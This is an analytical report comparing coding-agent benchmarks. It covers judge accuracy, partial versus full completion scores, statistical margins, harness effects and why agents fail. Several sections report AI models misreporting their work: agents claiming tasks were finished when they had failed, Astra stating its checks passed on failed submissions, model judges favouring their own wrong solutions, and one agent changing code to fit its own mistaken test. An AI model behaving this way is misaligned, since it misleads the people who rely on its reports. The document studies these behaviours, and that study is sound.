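Astra's verdicts contained almost no information about whether a solution was correct, because it accepted 41.6% of correct solutions and almost the same share of wrong ones. It judged both solutions in a pair correctly 8.6% of the time, and its acceptance rates imply that it misjudged both about 7% of the time. Opus 5.5 accepted far more of the wrong solutions (77.0%), but it did somewhat better overall because it also accepted 92.2% of the correct ones. Averaged over all ten reviewers, 53% of the verdicts were right.

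If a benchmark used one of these reviewers as its only grader, the choice of reviewer would largely determine the scores. Half of the solutions in the experiment were correct. Astra would have passed 41% of them and Opus 5.5 about 85%.

The reviewers were also biased towards their own work, even though they didn't know whose it was. The three GPT models each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions, but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. A model may accept its own mistakes because it would make the same ones again. This is a reason not to let a model judge a benchmark it competes in. In sudo L7, the judge comes from the same developer as two contestants, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither came near the top three, so any favouritism didn't decide first place, but it could still have raised their scores.

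Some of the reviewers' apparent errors may come from gaps in the hidden tests. A reviewer could reject a "correct" solution because of a real bug that the tests missed, which would make a strict reviewer such as Astra look worse than it is. Such gaps are less likely to explain why the GPT models were so much more lenient toward their own wrong solutions.

These results are weak evidence about judges that have a detailed list of criteria. The reviewers had to decide whether a whole solution was correct, and the wrong ones were hard to spot because the agents that wrote them had already submitted them as finished. Running code didn't help much. Nearly all the reviewers' own test suites ran, but even those written by Opus 5.5 failed the wrong solution and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. The reviewers mostly didn't know which situation to test, whereas a judge given a criterion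 such as "nobody can use the account, including on a phone that was already logged in" knows exactly what to test.

That probably explains part of the difference between the 53% accuracy here and the 83% to 86% agreement in the studies of judges with lists. The figures aren't directly comparable, because those studies used people's verdicts as the standard and included criteria that may have been easy to check. A fairer comparison would give the same judge the same submissions with and without the list. The BOBA result applies more to loosely worded criteria. A judge deciding whether "account deletion works correctly" is in much the same position as BOBA's reviewers.

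## Why meeting 69.9% of criteria can mean finishing 26.4% of tasks

The first agent in the web-shop example met five of seven criteria, or 71%, but didn't complete the task. An agent that did equally well on every task in a benchmark would have a criterion score of 71% and a full completion rate of zero. Another agent could get 71% on both by finishing 71 tasks out of 100 and meeting no criteria on the rest. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 69.9% and 26.4% lie between these extremes.

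### The two formulas

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks. Task $i$ has $m_i$ criteria, and the agent's submission meets $k_i$ of them. Then:

$$\text{criterion score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{m_i}$$

$$\text{full completion rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } k_i = m_i}{N}$$

Both formulas give every task the same weight. A benchmark builder could instead pool the criteria from all tasks and divide the number met by the total, which gives more weight to tasks with more criteria. If an agent meets all 4 criteria on a small task and 10 of 20 on a large one, the per-task average is 75%, but the pooled share is 14 out of 24, or 58%. The full completion rate is 50% either way.

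The most natural reading of Astra's 69.9% is as a per-task average. In that case, the finished tasks contribute 26.4 points, because Astra met 100% of their criteria. The other 43.5 points must come from the 73.6% of tasks that it didn't finish:

$$\frac{69.9 - 26.4}{100 - 26.4} \approx 59\%$$

So on the roughly 201 unfinished tasks, Astra met an average of 59% of the criteria. That figure would be somewhat different if the 69.9% were the share of all criteria met, pooled across tasks. For example, it would be about 65% if the finished tasks had only 15% of all criteria.

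Astra could have averaged 59% on the 201 unfinished tasks by meeting just over half the criteria on each, or by nearly finishing some and failing others completely. If every task had ten criteria, for example, it could have missed one criterion on 132 of the unfinished tasks and met none on the other 69, and the two headline scores would be the same.

### Why successes cluster

Suppose Astra had a 69.9% chance of meeting each criterion, regardless of how it did on the others. Its chance of completing a task with $m$ criteria would be $0.699^m$. That is 34% with three criteria, 24% with four and 3% with ten. A completion rate of 26.4% would therefore require fewer than four criteria on a typical task.

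Complex tasks usually have more criteria. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) uses 43 tasks from companies' production software, with 750 acceptance conditions in total, or about 17 per task. The best agent fully completed six of the tasks (14.0%). If the tasks in the Alibaba-led study have anywhere near that many criteria, Astra finished far more of them than it would have if meeting one criterion were independent of meeting the others. In that case, its successes must be clustered, with almost all criteria met on some tasks and several missed on others.

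Astra's successes cluster on other tests too. In *DVBench* (2026), agents write testbenches, programs that check chip designs for faults. All 95 tasks have the same five criteria. The testbench must compile, accept a correct design, catch all ten deliberately faulty versions, predict the design's output exactly, and reach 90% on each of four measures of how thoroughly it exercises the design. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba and several universities, had agents build scenes in the 3D-modelling program Blender and graded them on 2,651 yes-or-no criteria.

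The table compares Astra's completion rates with the ones that independence would predict from its criterion scores.

| Source | Criteria per task | Criterion score | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* | 4.1 | 82.2% | 45% | 72.1% |
| *DVBench* | 5 | 71.6% | 19% | 21.1% |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 10 (median) | 63.7% | 1% | 23.4% |
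| Fang and colleagues | 11.9 | 87.3% | 20% | 42.2% |

The predictions are rough because the number of criteria varies between tasks in three of the four benchmarks, and short lists are easier to complete by luck. Two of the benchmarks also weight some criteria more than others. But these complications are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

In DVBench, the gap looks small because the prediction treats all five criteria as equally hard. Astra's testbenches compiled on all 95 tasks but met the 90% thresholds on only 35. A complete task must meet every criterion, so Astra could have completed at most 35. Multiplying the success rates for the five criteria gives a prediction of 13 complete tasks, but Astra completed 20.

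There are two likely reasons for clustering. First, some tasks are easier than others, so an agent tends to meet all the criteria on an easy task and few on a hard one. Second, criteria within a task depend on the same work. In the web shop, an agent that searched for every place where the shop stores customer data would probably find both the session records and the mailing list, and so meet the third and fifth criteria. An agent whose code crashed when the customer pressed the button would fail the first, third, fourth and fifth.

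### How the choice of score changes the ranking

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark in which a user starts with a rough request and adds to it in stages. The benchmark tests requirements in groups of related behaviours. An agent completes a task only if its final version passes every group, including those from earlier stages, and breaks nothing that worked at the start. In the main setting, the agent gets up to two reports per stage about requirements it has failed to meet.

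In that setting, Astra completed 44 of the 61 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 43, even though DeepSeek met 86.5% of the final requirement groups and Astra met 82.2%. If the two percentages are per-task averages, Astra met about 36% of the groups on the tasks it failed, compared with 54% for DeepSeek.

The causes of failure help explain the difference between Astra and DeepSeek. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* attributes 18% of Astra's failures, or three tasks, mainly to software that wouldn't build or crashed when run. It attributes none of DeepSeek's failures mainly to this. Software that won't start fails nearly every check. Failing every group on three tasks would lower Astra's score by about five points, enough to account for the difference.

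A one-task lead is too small to show that Astra is better in this setting. Its lead was much clearer when the agents received all the requirements at the start and no failure reports, with Astra completing 59.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek 42.6%. Across all 12 models, the completion rate was 40.3% in that setting, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the agents also received failure reports.

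The rankings can differ much more among weak agents. One of the 13 configurations in *DVBench* met only 12% of the criteria but completed five tasks, while another met 33% and completed two. The first produced a compiling testbench for only 14 tasks but did well on several of them. The second produced one for 79 tasks but rarely got much further. A user who wanted any finished testbenches would prefer the first, but one who planned to repair the output might prefer the second.

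A model can have a higher average score than others without completing more tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested agents on 26 physics engineering tasks. Astra had the highest average score, 0.474, against 0.397 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.395 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but each of the three passed five tasks. Astra produced a valid design on all 16 tasks that required one, but only two of those designs met the engineering requirements.

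The full completion rate separates strong models more than the share of criteria met does, and separates weak models less. With twelve independent criteria per task, raising the chance of meeting each one from 40% to 50% would leave the completion rate below 0.03%, while raising it from 80% to 90% would lift the completion rate from 7% to 28%.

The BlenderWorld results fit this pattern even though the successes cluster. Astra beat the runner-up, Claude Opus 5, by 6.4 points on criteria and 16.6 points on completion. Near the bottom of the table, Kimi K3 beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 18.1 points on criteria but only 1.3 points, or three tasks, on completion.

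### Tasks that failed by one criterion

Fang and colleagues also counted how many criteria Astra missed on each task. Of the 223 tasks, Astra met every criterion on 94, missed one on 64, and missed two or more on the other 65.

If one missed criterion were allowed, Astra's completion rate would rise from 42% to 71%, so half of its incomplete submissions missed only one criterion. Some of those misses may be grading errors, since a model judged the submissions and one wrong verdict can make a complete task count as incomplete.

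Fang and colleagues caution that having only one unmet criterion doesn't mean the repair is easy. They give an example of a serious fault, though it isn't necessarily from one of the 64 near misses. Astra had to build a scene in which two people inspect a soybean field. Both people appear in the picture it submitted, but they vanish when viewed from the side because Astra built them to look right only from the chosen camera position. An artist who wanted to use the scene would have to model both people from scratch.

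A submission could also fail one criterion because of a wrong colour, which an artist could fix in seconds. BlenderWorld weights some criteria more heavily than others, but 83.3% are in the top category, so you can't tell much from the weights about how serious a particular miss is.

### The argument over partial credit

Partial credit is useful when tasks are so hard that few agents finish them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, included 24 tasks that none of the 15 models solved. All of those attempts count equally as failures in a full completion rate. But on 15 of the 24 tasks, at least one model scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so partial credit could distinguish some of the attempts. It can also show progress from one model to the next before either can complete a task.

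Failed attempts seem to contain information about a coding system's ability. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) judges code changes against written criteria without running the code. It ranked 15 coding systems using only changes that had failed their tests, and the ranking agreed with one based on how many problems each system solved. This evidence comes from a single benchmark, but the agreement is hard to explain if all failed code is equally bad.

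*E2E-SWE* (2026), which asks agents to build whole codebases from scratch, gives no partial credit because one missing behaviour can make a program unusable even if it passes many other tests. A correct monthly sales report doesn't help a customer of the web shop who can't log in. *E2E-SWE* also argues that counting only complete solutions weights each task equally. That is an advantage over pooling criteria across all tasks, but not over averaging the per-task scores, which also weights tasks equally.

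The objection about usability is weaker when the unmet criteria are less important. The web shop could probably release account deletion before fixing the newsletter, especially if the agent had reported the problem. Full completion counts that omission as a failure, just as it would an error that deleted every order. Pass rules with mandatory criteria, like the one Qiao and colleagues use, are a compromise, though someone still has to decide which criteria are mandatory.

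The criterion score also depends on how the builders divide up the requirements. The web shop's seventh criterion requires that other customers can still log in and buy things. If the builders split it in two, the first agent would meet six of eight criteria and its score would rise from 71% to 75%, even though its code and the requirements were the same. The full completion rate wouldn't change. A 69.9% on one benchmark is therefore hard to compare with a 69.9% on another, even if the tasks are equally difficult.

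An agent that does nothing can pass regression tests, and it can meet some other criteria too. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark about professional spreadsheets, has 72 criteria that forbid an answer from including anything outside the correct set, which an empty answer could meet. An empty answer never completes a task, though, because the agent must also supply the required information. *GDP.xlsx* ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. Benchmark builders who want to give partial credit can run the grader on the untouched starting files and report that score as a baseline. The baseline in *SWE-Clar* is zero, so any credit there reflects something the agent did.

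Publishing both scores is better than publishing only one. A count of tasks by number of missed criteria would be better still, because it would show whether Astra's 59% score on unfinished tasks came from near misses or widespread partial failure.

### The time needed to finish

Neither score measures how long a person would need to make the work acceptable. Meeting 59% of the criteria doesn't mean that 41% of the work is left, because some criteria take longer to satisfy than others, and agents may tend to miss those.

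Finding the fault may also take longer than fixing it. An engineer who knew about the web shop's mailing list could probably add the missing deletion in a few minutes. But according to the agent's closing message, account deletion works, and the engineer doesn't have the grader's list of seven criteria. They might learn about the mailing list only when a former customer complained. Even a fully completed task takes some human time, because someone has to review the code to confirm that it is complete.

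Sending failed work back to the agent often doesn't fix it. When a FeatureLoop stage failed and the agent received reports of what was wrong, it got everything working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. In 20.9% of cases where an agent repaired one requirement, another stated requirement remained unmet. Some of these had never been met, and the agent had broken others while making later changes.

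*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* counts the correction messages each model needed, a closer measure of human effort. Astra needed 2.00 per task and Hy3, the weakest model, needed 4.03. But an automated system wrote the messages using test results, so the count leaves out the time a person would spend trying the software, noticing a fault and describing it.

Researchers could measure the remaining work directly by timing engineers as they bring unfinished submissions up to an acceptable standard. They would also need to time a second group making the same changes from the untouched repository, because repairing a submission that meets most criteria could still take longer than writing the change from scratch.

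## How the ten models were run and ranked

GPT-6 Astra came first among ten models by finishing about 72 of 273 tasks. The study's headline results don't name the other nine models or give their scores, so the size of Astra's lead is unknown. Luck could easily explain a lead of three tasks, but almost certainly not a lead of thirty. The harness, reasoning effort, time limit and number of attempts are also unknown. On another benchmark, changing the harness moved one model's score by 20 points.

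### The margin of error

The 273 tasks stand in for a much larger set of changes that somebody might request, and a different 273 would give a somewhat different score. If the tasks are a random sample and Astra tried each one once, the standard error of its completion rate is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.264 \times 0.736}{273}} \approx 0.027$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 21% to 32%.

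The margin around Astra's 69.9% criterion score depends on how its partial scores were spread. If Astra met 59% of the criteria on every unfinished task, the margin would be about 2 points. If it nearly finished some tasks and met almost no criteria on the others, the margin could reach 5.4 points.

Both intervals are probably too narrow. Benchmark builders often take many tasks from one repository (SWE-Atlas has 284 tasks from 18 repositories), and an agent that can't get a project to build may fail every task from it, so 273 tasks would provide less information than 273 independent ones. The intervals also don't account for grading errors and impossible tasks, which a larger sample wouldn't remove.

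The winner's score is also likely to be slightly too high. If several of the ten models were about equally good, the one that the tasks happened to suit best would come first, and it would probably score a little lower on a new set of tasks.

### Comparing two models task by task

Both models in any comparison tried the same tasks, so the evidence for which is better comes from the tasks that only one of them finished. Tasks that both finished or both failed don't help to decide. Checking whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap doesn't take these shared tasks into account.

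Fang and colleagues published these counts for BlenderWorld, their 3D-modelling benchmark. Of its 223 tasks, Astra and Claude Opus 5 both completed 40, Astra alone completed 54, Opus 5 alone completed 17, and neither completed 112. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a split as lopsided as 54 to 17 would be less than one in 10,000. Astra was clearly better than Opus 5 on that benchmark, although even the weakest model, MiniMax-M3, completed one task that Astra didn't.

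Completion rates alone don't show how easily chance could explain a gap between two models, because that also depends on how many tasks both models finished. For example, if the runner-up in the Alibaba-led study finished 60 tasks, 12 fewer than Astra, the published rates would be 22.0% and 26.4% regardless of the overlap. If the two models had 57 finished tasks in common, Astra would have finished 15 that the runner-up didn't, and the runner-up 3 that Astra didn't. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they had only 36 finished tasks in common, the split would be 36 to 24, which could happen by chance about 15% of the time.

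As a rule of thumb, a lead is hard to explain by chance if it exceeds twice the square root of the number of tasks that only one of the two models finished. Such tasks made up 32% of BlenderWorld. The same share of 273 tasks would be 87, so Astra would need a lead of about 19 tasks, which it would have if the runner-up finished 53 or fewer (about 19%). A smaller lead would be enough if models agree more often on software tasks than on 3D scenes, as they may.

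A task-by-task comparison can also show that two models are good at different things. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six. Someone choosing one for a particular project would learn more from trying both than from the averages.

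### Repeated attempts

An agent can finish a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Qiao and colleagues ran five models three times each on 70 web-application problems. On average, a model succeeded in all three runs on 26.9% of the problems, in one or two runs on 48.6%, and in none on 24.6%.

The same runs could therefore yield three very different success rates. The models succeeded every time on 27% of problems, in 52% of all runs, and at least once on 75% of problems. A 26.4% completion rate would be much worse if it counted the best of several attempts than if it required all of them to succeed.

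The three runs also allow an estimate of how much of the variance in a score comes from the attempt and how much from the choice of tasks. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, its chance of a mixed result in three runs is $3p(1-p)$. The variance of a single run is $p(1-p)$, so its average here is a third of the 48.6% mixed-result rate, or about 0.16. At a success rate near 52%, the total variance of a single result is about 0.25. Roughly two thirds of the variance therefore came from the attempt, including any inconsistency in the judge model that graded it.

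If Astra's results on the 273 tasks were equally variable between attempts, running each task three times would reduce the margin of error from 5.2 points to about 3.9. Even unlimited attempts would leave a margin of about 3.1 points, which only more tasks would reduce.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, directly measured how much Astra's score varied between runs. The standard deviation was 2.5 points, compared with 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. The benchmark had only 32 tasks, so luck affected scores more than it would over 273. According to the paper, one run can't rank agents that are a few points apart.

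### Writing code with and without running it

The instructions and tools a model receives can affect its results as much as luck does. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 417 changes to software for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, drawn from 30 real projects. A model completes a task only if every command that builds and tests the software succeeds.

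In the "oracle" setting, the model receives the request, the project's introductory notes and the full contents of every non-test file that the reference solution modifies. It then writes all its edits in one pass. It can't open another file, compile the code or run a test. In the agent setting, the model has to find the right files itself, but it can explore the repository, run its code and correct mistakes. Each model had one run per task. Some of the results:

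| Model | Oracle | Agent | Harness for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 58.3% | Codex |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.6% | 58.0% | Codex |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.5% | 56.7% | Codex |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.3% | 55.3% | OpenCode |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.4% | 43.3% | OpenCode |

In the oracle setting, the first agent in the web-shop example would have received files that included the code for active sessions and the mailing list, which it never found. But it couldn't have run the tests that showed it had broken the monthly sales report.

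All five models did better when they could explore and run code than when they were told where to edit. Astra's and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's code compiled on every task even in the oracle setting, so compiler errors don't explain the difference for those two models. They probably gained from running tests and seeing the software do the wrong thing, or from reading related files that didn't need editing.

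Astra led in both settings, but its lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 24.9 points to 3.0. The smaller gap is about a dozen tasks, which could be luck. The two models also ran in different harnesses, so the gap may not come from the models alone.

### Harnesses, time limits and computers

The choice of harness can change a close ranking. In Qiao and colleagues' test of five models, GLM-5.3 came last in the OpenHands harness, with a success rate of 40.00%, but second in OpenCode, with 49.05%.

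Part of a harness's advantage may be speed. *Benchmarks as Software* compared Codex with Terminus-2, a simpler harness, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank from 30 points to 5 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

More than half of the failed attempts in that study ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though different models ran in each. A strict time limit is reasonable if users care about waiting, but the score then measures speed as well as ability. If a study reports only the score, readers can't tell whether the agent went wrong or was still working when time ran out.

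Scores also depend on the computer used to run the tests. Some Terminal-Bench tasks had such tight memory or disk limits that even the reference solution reached them. Services that run these tests also differ in how they enforce memory limits and connect to the network. After the benchmark's release, 12 of its 89 tasks broke because they relied on packages, websites or other outside services that had changed. An unchanged model could score lower on the same benchmark a few months later.

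Fixing these and other faults changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places. The order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, also found that rankings changed little across harnesses. It ran twelve models in a minimal harness and in four that people use in practice. Of 264 comparisons between pairs of models, 251 had the same result as in the minimal harness, and no model moved more than two places overall. GLM-5.3's jump is consistent with this, because it was one of only five models with fairly similar scores, and *MultiVerse* averages over four kinds of task. Within a single kind, models moved by up to four places.

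With a different harness, the runner-up in the Alibaba-led study could have beaten Astra if their scores were close, but a mediocre model would have been much less likely to finish first.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't always help. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), agents work for simulated users with their own preferences, and an attempt passes only if it completes the task and satisfies the user. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40 of 100 tasks at medium effort and 39 at high effort. Astra passed 48 at its maximum setting. Evaluation errors and tasks that never ran count as failures, so the true rates may be higher.

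### Commercial and open-weight models

The gap between commercial and open-weight models also depends on the set-up. In *MultiVerse*, Astra averaged 68.2% across the four everyday harnesses, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached 52.4% in its best one. But when *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) ran 18 models on SWE-bench Verified in GitHub's Copilot harness, Kimi K3 scored 88.4% and Astra 84.4%. The second result is weaker evidence of how the models perform on new work, because SWE-bench Verified's answers have leaked.

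Open-weight models seem to catch up when they get more feedback. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Kimi K3 completed 12 fewer of the 61 tasks than Astra when agents received all the requirements at once, but only one fewer when the requirements arrived in stages with failure reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught up similarly on the graphics-processor tasks once it could run its code.

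This may be because Astra gets more right on the first try and so has less to correct, or because the scores bunch together when the remaining tasks are faulty or too hard for every model. Either way, a study that gives agents a good set of tests to run will probably find a smaller gap than one that doesn't.

Which comparison matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a commercial model depends on how they will use it. An engineer who plans to test each attempt and send it back with corrections may lose little by choosing an open-weight model, while one who wants to give an agent a complete request and leave it alone has more reason to pay for Astra.

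### Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on the two coding indices described earlier. It isn't known whether Fable 5.1 was among the ten models in the Alibaba-led study, so Astra may not have had to beat it. The table adds two other tests that included both models.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, coding agent index | 67 | 70 |
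| Epoch AI's software-engineering index, from Lee | 164 | 167 |
| sudo L7, from Heiner and colleagues | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| *PersonaCodeBench* | 48% | 39% |

The sudo L7 difference is only two attempts out of 180. Some of the three-point gap in Artificial Analysis' index may come from differences between harnesses, because each model ran in its own developer's harness. That is still sensible, since many customers use the models that way. Epoch AI's index depends less on the peculiarities of any one benchmark, but is a weaker guide to how a model would do on a particular kind of work.

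*PersonaCodeBench* draws its tasks from several older benchmarks, and the top model differs by source. Astra had the highest pass rate on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 on those from SWE-bench-Live, and GPT-6.1 Sol on those from DeepSWE. Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied the most, passing 65.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and none from DeepSWE. Some of these groups are small, but the differences are large enough that a ranking on 273 tasks from one source may not hold for tasks from another.

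### Alibaba's commercial interest

Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which compete with Astra. According to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026), the company announced its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November and said it had beaten Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests. Qwen4-Max is a commercial model with closed weights, though Alibaba has released other models openly. Alibaba also sells a coding tool, Qoder. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月*, describes a July report in which the market research firm IDC gave Qoder a 47.6% share, more than the next four products combined.

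A company in this position could favour its own models without falsifying anything. It could choose tasks or a harness that suits them, or leave out a strong rival. It could also have trained a model on similar tasks, perhaps without the benchmark team knowing.

Favouritism towards Qwen is a poor explanation for OpenAI's model coming first, however. BlenderWorld, which Alibaba researchers also helped to write, ranked Astra first too. Alibaba's interest in Qwen matters more for the rest of the ranking. Second place would be good publicity for Qwen, and leaving out a stronger model such as Fable 5.1 could move Qwen up a place without changing its score.

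The headline results don't show whether one of Alibaba's Qwen models took part. Qwen's record on other teams' tests is too uneven to predict where one would have placed. Qwen3.8 Max had the best success rate in the web-application test from JD.com, which competes with Alibaba in online retail. On the software and reverse-engineering tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it scored 0.75 to Astra's 0.74. But it scored about half as high as Astra in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and on sudo L7, where it passed 16.7% of its attempts.

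Many benchmark builders have a commercial interest. Toptal, which wrote *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, earns money by placing human engineers, and OpenAI audits benchmarks on which its own models compete. Outsiders can check such work if the builders publish each model's result on every task, the run settings, and enough of the tasks to repeat part of the test. Another team could then rerun Astra and the highest-placed Qwen model in the same harness and see whether they ranked in the same order.

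## Where coding agents stop short, and how other tests compare

GPT-6 Astra failed to fully complete about 201 of the 273 tasks, and the headline figures don't show why. On other benchmarks, researchers have traced some failures by Astra and its rivals to a cause. The agents in those studies stopped more often because they wrongly believed they had finished than because they ran out of time, which was rare.

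### Mods that failed in the running game

In *GameSWE*, the agent repairs or writes a mod without having the game or seeing the tests, though it can read and edit the mod's code and run commands. The grader then builds the mod, loads it into the real game and runs tests that might reload a saved world, kill and revive a player, or restart the server. The agent completes the task only if every test passes, including the regression tests, and the game shuts down cleanly.

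Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69.0% of the tasks and Astra 61.0%, averaged over 12 games. The other attempts failed at these stages:

| Stage of failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed nothing | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Before any test ran | 10 | 4 | 113 |
| In a test of the requested fix or feature | 45 | 37 | 389 |
| After passing all of those tests | 2 | 5 | 16 |
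| Total | 57 | 47 | 617 |

Nine of Astra's ten early failures came from two games. In four, Astra's repairs to RimWorld mods wouldn't compile because it had used functions the game doesn't have or given existing ones the wrong inputs. The other five were attempts to build new add-ons for Garry's Mod. Those tasks allow only certain files in the finished add-on, and Astra left others in, once including its own checking script. No model completed any of these five tasks, so they may be unusually strict.

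A person writing a RimWorld mod would have the game installed and see a compile error within seconds. So Astra's 61.0% probably understates how useful the model would be to someone who could run the game and report what went wrong.

The 45 failures in the middle of the table are harder to excuse. In one, Astra fixed a mod for Don't Starve Together and passed 18 of 19 tests. It failed the last test, which loads a statue saved before the player switched on a certain option and checks that marble can still repair it. The first agent in the web-shop example made a similar mistake when it didn't account for the phone that was already logged in.

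Astra rarely broke what already worked. Ignoring the regression tests would have raised its completion rate by only 1.7 points. The builders wrote 140 extra regression tests for the 57 tasks that had none, and every submission that had delivered the requested change passed them. But these mods are small, and the typical repair task starts from about 9,000 lines of code, so there is less to break than in a large repository.

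### Chains of requests

Developers often ask an agent to build something and then extend it over the following weeks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests this with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. One chain starts with a program that runs code written in Lua 5.1, a version of the Lua programming language, and updates it release by release to version 5.5. Every request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, including its mistakes. The agent has two to four hours for each request and solves the task only if it earns full credit on every one.

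Nine models tried each task four times. Some of the results:

| Model | Steps passed | Attempts that solved the whole task | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |

No model solved 38 of the 69 tasks in any attempt.

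Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes may spoil later work, but the same pattern would also appear if some tasks were harder than others throughout. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, an experiment that Zeng and colleagues leave for later.

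About two thirds of attempts had already failed a step within the first fifth of a chain, so accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation. When the agent starts with little or no code, the first step alone requires building a complete working system. For a program that runs PHP, the language behind many websites, the reference solution to that step is about 37,000 lines long.

Astra's success rate also varied by type of work. It succeeded in 17.3% of its attempts at migration, which means moving an old project to newer tools, but in only 2.5% of its attempts at version upgrades like the Lua task.

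Fable 5.1's large lead over Astra comes almost entirely from the 18 tasks about making software faster. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 33 of 72 attempts at those tasks, and Astra in 4. On the other 51 tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 16 of 204 attempts and Astra in 15. Developers therefore have good reason to choose Fable 5.1 for making code faster, but the solve rates give no reason to prefer either model for the other work in the benchmark.

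### Stopping too early

The agents in *Multi-step SWE* usually had time left when they failed. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used between a quarter and just over a third of the time allowed.

Zeng and colleagues examined the agents' closing messages in a sample of 2,157 steps. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. It blamed the time limit in 3%, and the remaining 19% had no closing message.

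Some models' reports of success are more reliable than others'. When Opus 5.5 reported a step as complete without naming a problem, the step failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% of its steps overall. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports were almost no evidence of success. Opus 5.5 also labelled the messages, which might have favoured the Claude models, though it didn't know which model had written each one. A second round of labelling gave the same result 94.5% of the time, which shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't rule out bias.

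Astra's reports in *GameSWE* were also unreliable. It submitted all 57 failed attempts as complete, 33 of them with a statement that its own checks had passed. Opus 5.5 included such a statement in 10 of its 47 failures. These statements may be true, since an agent's checks can pass without covering what happens in the game, but a person who reads "all checks pass" will probably review the work less carefully.

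Writing more tests doesn't help much if they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. In *Multi-step SWE*, an agent running Qwen 3.8 Max put two inputs in the wrong order in a test for an email server. It then changed the server to match the test, although the official standard was in its workspace.

Tests that someone else wrote can also give false confidence. Fable 5.1 built a program that positions the elements of a web page, and it passed every test the agent could see. Only two of those tests covered floats, the elements that text flows around, and the program calculated the sizes of floats incorrectly. The hidden tests included 22 tests of floats.

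A better check could have prevented one of Astra's failures. While migrating an old Java project, Astra upgraded a library called Guice from version 2.0 to 5.1, although nobody had asked it to. The new version changed how the application handled two web requests, and Astra didn't notice. In a successful attempt at the same step, an agent made the same upgrade but then compared the application's behaviour with the original's, saw the difference and went back to the old version.

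That comparison worked because it didn't depend on the agent's own idea of correct behaviour. An agent adding a new feature has no old version to compare against, so it needs another independent standard, such as a published test suite or a second program that does the same job. In a successful attempt at a task about encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 built an established test suite from the available materials and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon checked its work against only one existing program in an attempt that failed.

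Agents also dismissed warning signs they had found. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program produced "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* provides similar evidence. No model scored above 0.2 out of 1 on nine of its tasks, so the agents had missed more than a final step. Eight of the nine tasks required the agent to audit and repair existing work.

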